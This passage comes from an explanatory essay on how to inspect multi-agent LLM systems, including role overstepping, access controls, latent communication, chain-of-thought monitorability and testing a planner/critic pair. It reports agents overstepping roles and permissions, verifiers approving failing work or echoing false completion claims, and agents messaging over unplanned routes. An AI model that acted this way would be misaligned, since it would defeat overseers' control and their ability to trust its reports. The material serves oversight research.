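In many systems, only a paragraph of instructions makes one agent a critic and another a planner. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, measured how often agents do another role's job in ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer write software together. In ChatDev with a 7-billion-parameter model, at least one agent overstepped its role in 42.7% of 1,200 tasks. In MetaGPT with an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 25.3%. One code reviewer, instructed to give only comments and suggestions, gave some and then began writing a new version of the program.

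These models are small by 2026 standards. Larger ones overstepped less, though a model with 14 billion parameters still did so in 35.8% of tasks. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to identify overstepping and checked its judgements by hand.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* In 1,642 recorded runs from seven systems, disobeying a role accounted for only 1.5% of the failures. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted every task with an overstep, including those that turned out well. An inspector needs to know how many tasks involve an overstep to judge whether a diagram is accurate, and what share of failures oversteps account for to understand why a system fails.

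Tasks with an overstep took 86% longer in ChatDev and scored 21% lower for quality. Difficult tasks might cause both the overstepping and the poor results, but Yang and colleagues also intervened. They ran the model on the same tasks with and without a role's instructions and averaged the difference in its internal activity, which gave them a direction v for that role. A simple classifier estimated the probability p that the agent was overstepping, and at each step they changed the activity h to

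h + αpv

where α sets the strength of the push. This cut the share of tasks with an overstep from 42.7% to 7.8% and raised quality by 11%. Overstepping therefore probably does some harm, although the push may have helped in other ways too. A constant push cut the share to 5.9% but occasionally made the agents write nonsense.

The classifier's estimate for the code reviewer began to rise before the reviewer had written anything outside its role. Someone with access to the model's activity could get a warning that isn't in the log.

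Overstepping is harder to define than these figures suggest. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) compares each agent's behaviour with every role description. A critic whose text is closer to the planner's description than to its own has probably overstepped. But roles can legitimately overlap. *ATC* (2026) gives reasoning, the use of evidence and clarification as examples of what several roles may share.

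Designers can also enforce roles with access controls. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent in its own container. The planner can read the full requirements but can't change the code, while the executor can change the code but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work. On 25 tasks, these teams succeeded about as often as teams whose roles were set only by instructions. But verifiers with only instructions tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 times for verifiers in containers, where the edits could not succeed.

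Enforcement also increased the number of times the executor did its own planning from 261 to 416, perhaps because the executor had to fill gaps in the brief. This made the diagram more accurate about which part edits but less accurate about which part plans. An inspector could not have detected either change from success rates alone.

An agent can also exceed its permissions without taking over anyone else's job. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that do this while trying to do good work. They might read more data than the task needs, use a tool for a new purpose, affect people outside the task, or store information for later. Each step can seem reasonable in the log, so an inspector should compare everything the agent did with the permissions it had at the start.

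### Messages that people cannot read

Herd's argument depends on agents communicating in a language that people can read. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats text as a bottleneck, because a model discards information when it turns its internal activity into words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 entries, choosing one conveys at most about 17 bits. A layer of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, though the model may use only a small part of it.

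The alternative is latent communication, which the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines as passing internal activity from one agent to another without converting it to words. One version, *StateBridge*, rotates the sender's final-layer activity to fit the receiver's input and places it before the receiver's prompt. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) uses a small trained network to translate the activity. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the agents also reason in a series of internal states between messages, without writing out any steps.

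*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a planner, a refiner and a solver connected by trained links of this kind. A version that communicated in text could have the same diagram. An arrow shows that information passes between two boxes but not whether a person could understand it, so an inspector has to find out what is sent between them.

An inspector could still learn something from internal states by recording them, training a classifier to detect particular information in them, or replacing one message with another and seeing what the receiver does, as in an interchange intervention. But she would need access to the models and a separate test for each question, whereas anyone can read a sentence and notice something they weren't looking for.

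### What written reasoning is evidence of

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector may hope to use this text as a record of what happened inside a box. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that this hope combines several questions: whether the inspector can see the reasoning, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, whether researchers can find a compact mechanism responsible for the behaviour, and whether a monitor (a person or program that checks the system) can detect the behaviour the inspector cares about.

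Two case studies of three open models show that a monitor can be useful when nobody understands the mechanism, and that evidence about what happens inside a model doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. In one, the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities. Measurements and ablations of their internal activity suggested that they represented the relevant information and that it influenced what they did. Yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even though it could see the reference answer. In the other, the models answered factual questions that came with a hint from an authority. The monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but seven different analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

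*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of how developers train them afterwards. This makes the reasoning of large models more informative, but a model can follow every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced its answer. For example, a critic might approve a delivery route after writing that the route avoids the wards at mealtimes. If changing "avoids" to "crosses" makes the critic reject the route, the written step affects its decision. But the planner's confident tone may also have influenced the critic, even though the critic's reasoning doesn't mention it.

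Some mismatches are easier to find, such as those between an agent's reasoning and its next action. An inspector can look for these by comparing the two in the log. They made up 13.2% of failures in the runs that Cemri and colleagues studied.

She will get only limited help from developers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied the question in separate research but does not systematically report such tests in its safety reports. Outside researchers have evaluated 18 frontier models, so comparisons across developers are possible. Results from before and after the later stages of training would be especially useful, because they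 would show whether those stages had made the written reasoning less faithful.

### Inspecting a planner and a critic

Suppose the hospital now uses two language-model agents to schedule its delivery robots. The planner reads the day's deliveries and writes a schedule. The critic compares the schedule with the hospital's rules, such as keeping robots out of the wards at mealtimes, and either approves it or returns it with comments. A dispatch program sends approved schedules to the robots. The diagram has arrows in both directions between planner and critic, and one from the critic to dispatch. An inspector can test each of the diagram's four claims.

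She first tests whether the boxes are separate parts. She runs the system on 200 old delivery lists, with and without the critic, and counts the schedules that break a rule. She also tries a fake critic that sends schedules back to the planner at random, because a second draft may be better even if the comments are useless. Then she asks the developer to update the planner, and gives the critic the same schedules as before. If its verdicts change more than they usually do between runs, the two boxes probably share a model. Finally, she replaces the critic's model with one from another company, which may catch mistakes that the planner and the old critic both miss.

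Removal tests can produce opposite results for the same system. When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from teams doing 155 tasks with one model, the average partial score rose by 5.5 points. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed their runs on 28 tasks with six models and found that removing the verifier lowered the share of tasks passed by 11 to 12 points. The tasks, models and scores differed. Scoring can matter a lot because the default grader fails work that lacks a sign-off. Full teams beat fully informed single agents by 19.5 points under that grader, but by only 4.9 when the researchers ignored missing sign-offs. Only the verifier can sign off, so the sign-off rule may also explain some of the harm from removing the verifier.

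The inspector should therefore choose the tasks and the score before she removes anything. Even then, the planner might work more carefully without a critic, which would hide what the critic normally contributes. She could also miss a rare benefit. If the critic prevents a serious mistake in one schedule out of 200, there is a 37% chance that her 200 lists contain no example.

To check the arrows, the inspector compares the diagram with a log of every message, file, memory entry and tool call. The log should come from the computer's own records, because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong. The log might show that the planner saves notes in a shared memory and the critic reads them, although the diagram has no arrow for this. The inspector can then block the critic's access to the notes and see whether its verdicts change.

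A log shows that a message arrived but not that the receiver used it. In *TeamBench*, the planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and results. An executor can act on a requirement without repeating its wording, so the 24% is a lower limit on use. Two boxes that use the same model can also share assumptions without sending them to each other. Failures may also be hard to find from the log alone. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models asked to judge the causes may disagree.

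The log also covers only the routes that somebody thought to record. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages over a route nobody had planned. An inspector who finds no routes missing from the diagram should say which routes she checked.

To test the order, she delays the critic's replies, the planner's revisions and the tools by different amounts. She looks for any schedule that reaches the robots before the critic has approved it. She also checks whether the critic can approve the first draft while the planner is replacing it, so that the second draft goes out unapproved. The Therac-25 combined settings for two treatments in a similar way. The developer can prevent such a mix-up by numbering the drafts and having dispatch accept only the number that the critic approved.

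Timing can affect what the critic decides as well as when. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research on debating agents in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. She could therefore have the critic record a verdict before it sees the planner's defence of the schedule, and compare that verdict with the one it gives afterwards. She needs to repeat each test, because a language model can give different answers even when the timing is the same. Even then, she may never try the delay that matters, just as someone testing the Therac-25 at random moments could easily have missed one of its faults.

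The remaining claim is that the critic finds mistakes. To test it, she gives the critic some schedules with planted mistakes and others that she knows are sound, then counts how many bad ones it approves and how many good ones it rejects. In *TeamBench*, verifiers approved 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict, or 22% if missing verdicts count as failures to approve. They rejected less than 19% of the good work. The rate of wrong approvals ranged from 36% to 77% for compact models from three companies, so stronger models might do better. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished.

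How much an approval is worth also depends on the planner. If a share q of schedules are faulty, and the critic approves a share a of the faulty ones and g of the good ones, then the share of approved schedules that are faulty is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)g)

The table uses 0.49 for a and 0.85 for g.

| Faulty schedules before review | Faulty schedules among those approved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 13% |
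| 60% | 46% |

With a good planner, even this critic's approvals are usually right, so the hospital might trust the critic. If the planner gets worse, the same critic will approve many more bad schedules.

Asking a person to confirm the verdict may not help much. In 17 sessions of a pilot by Kim and colleagues, one person worked with two agents. The typical session lasted three minutes and involved two actions, and 16 of the 17 ended in approval.

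The inspector should plant some of the mistakes in confident, well-written schedules and include some sound schedules that are clumsily written, so that a critic that judges by style will do badly. But she can plant only mistakes she has thought of. If all of them break a written rule, she won't find out whether the critic would notice a schedule that follows every rule but sends all the robots to the same lift. She should also check whether the critic rewrites schedules, because nobody would then review its version.
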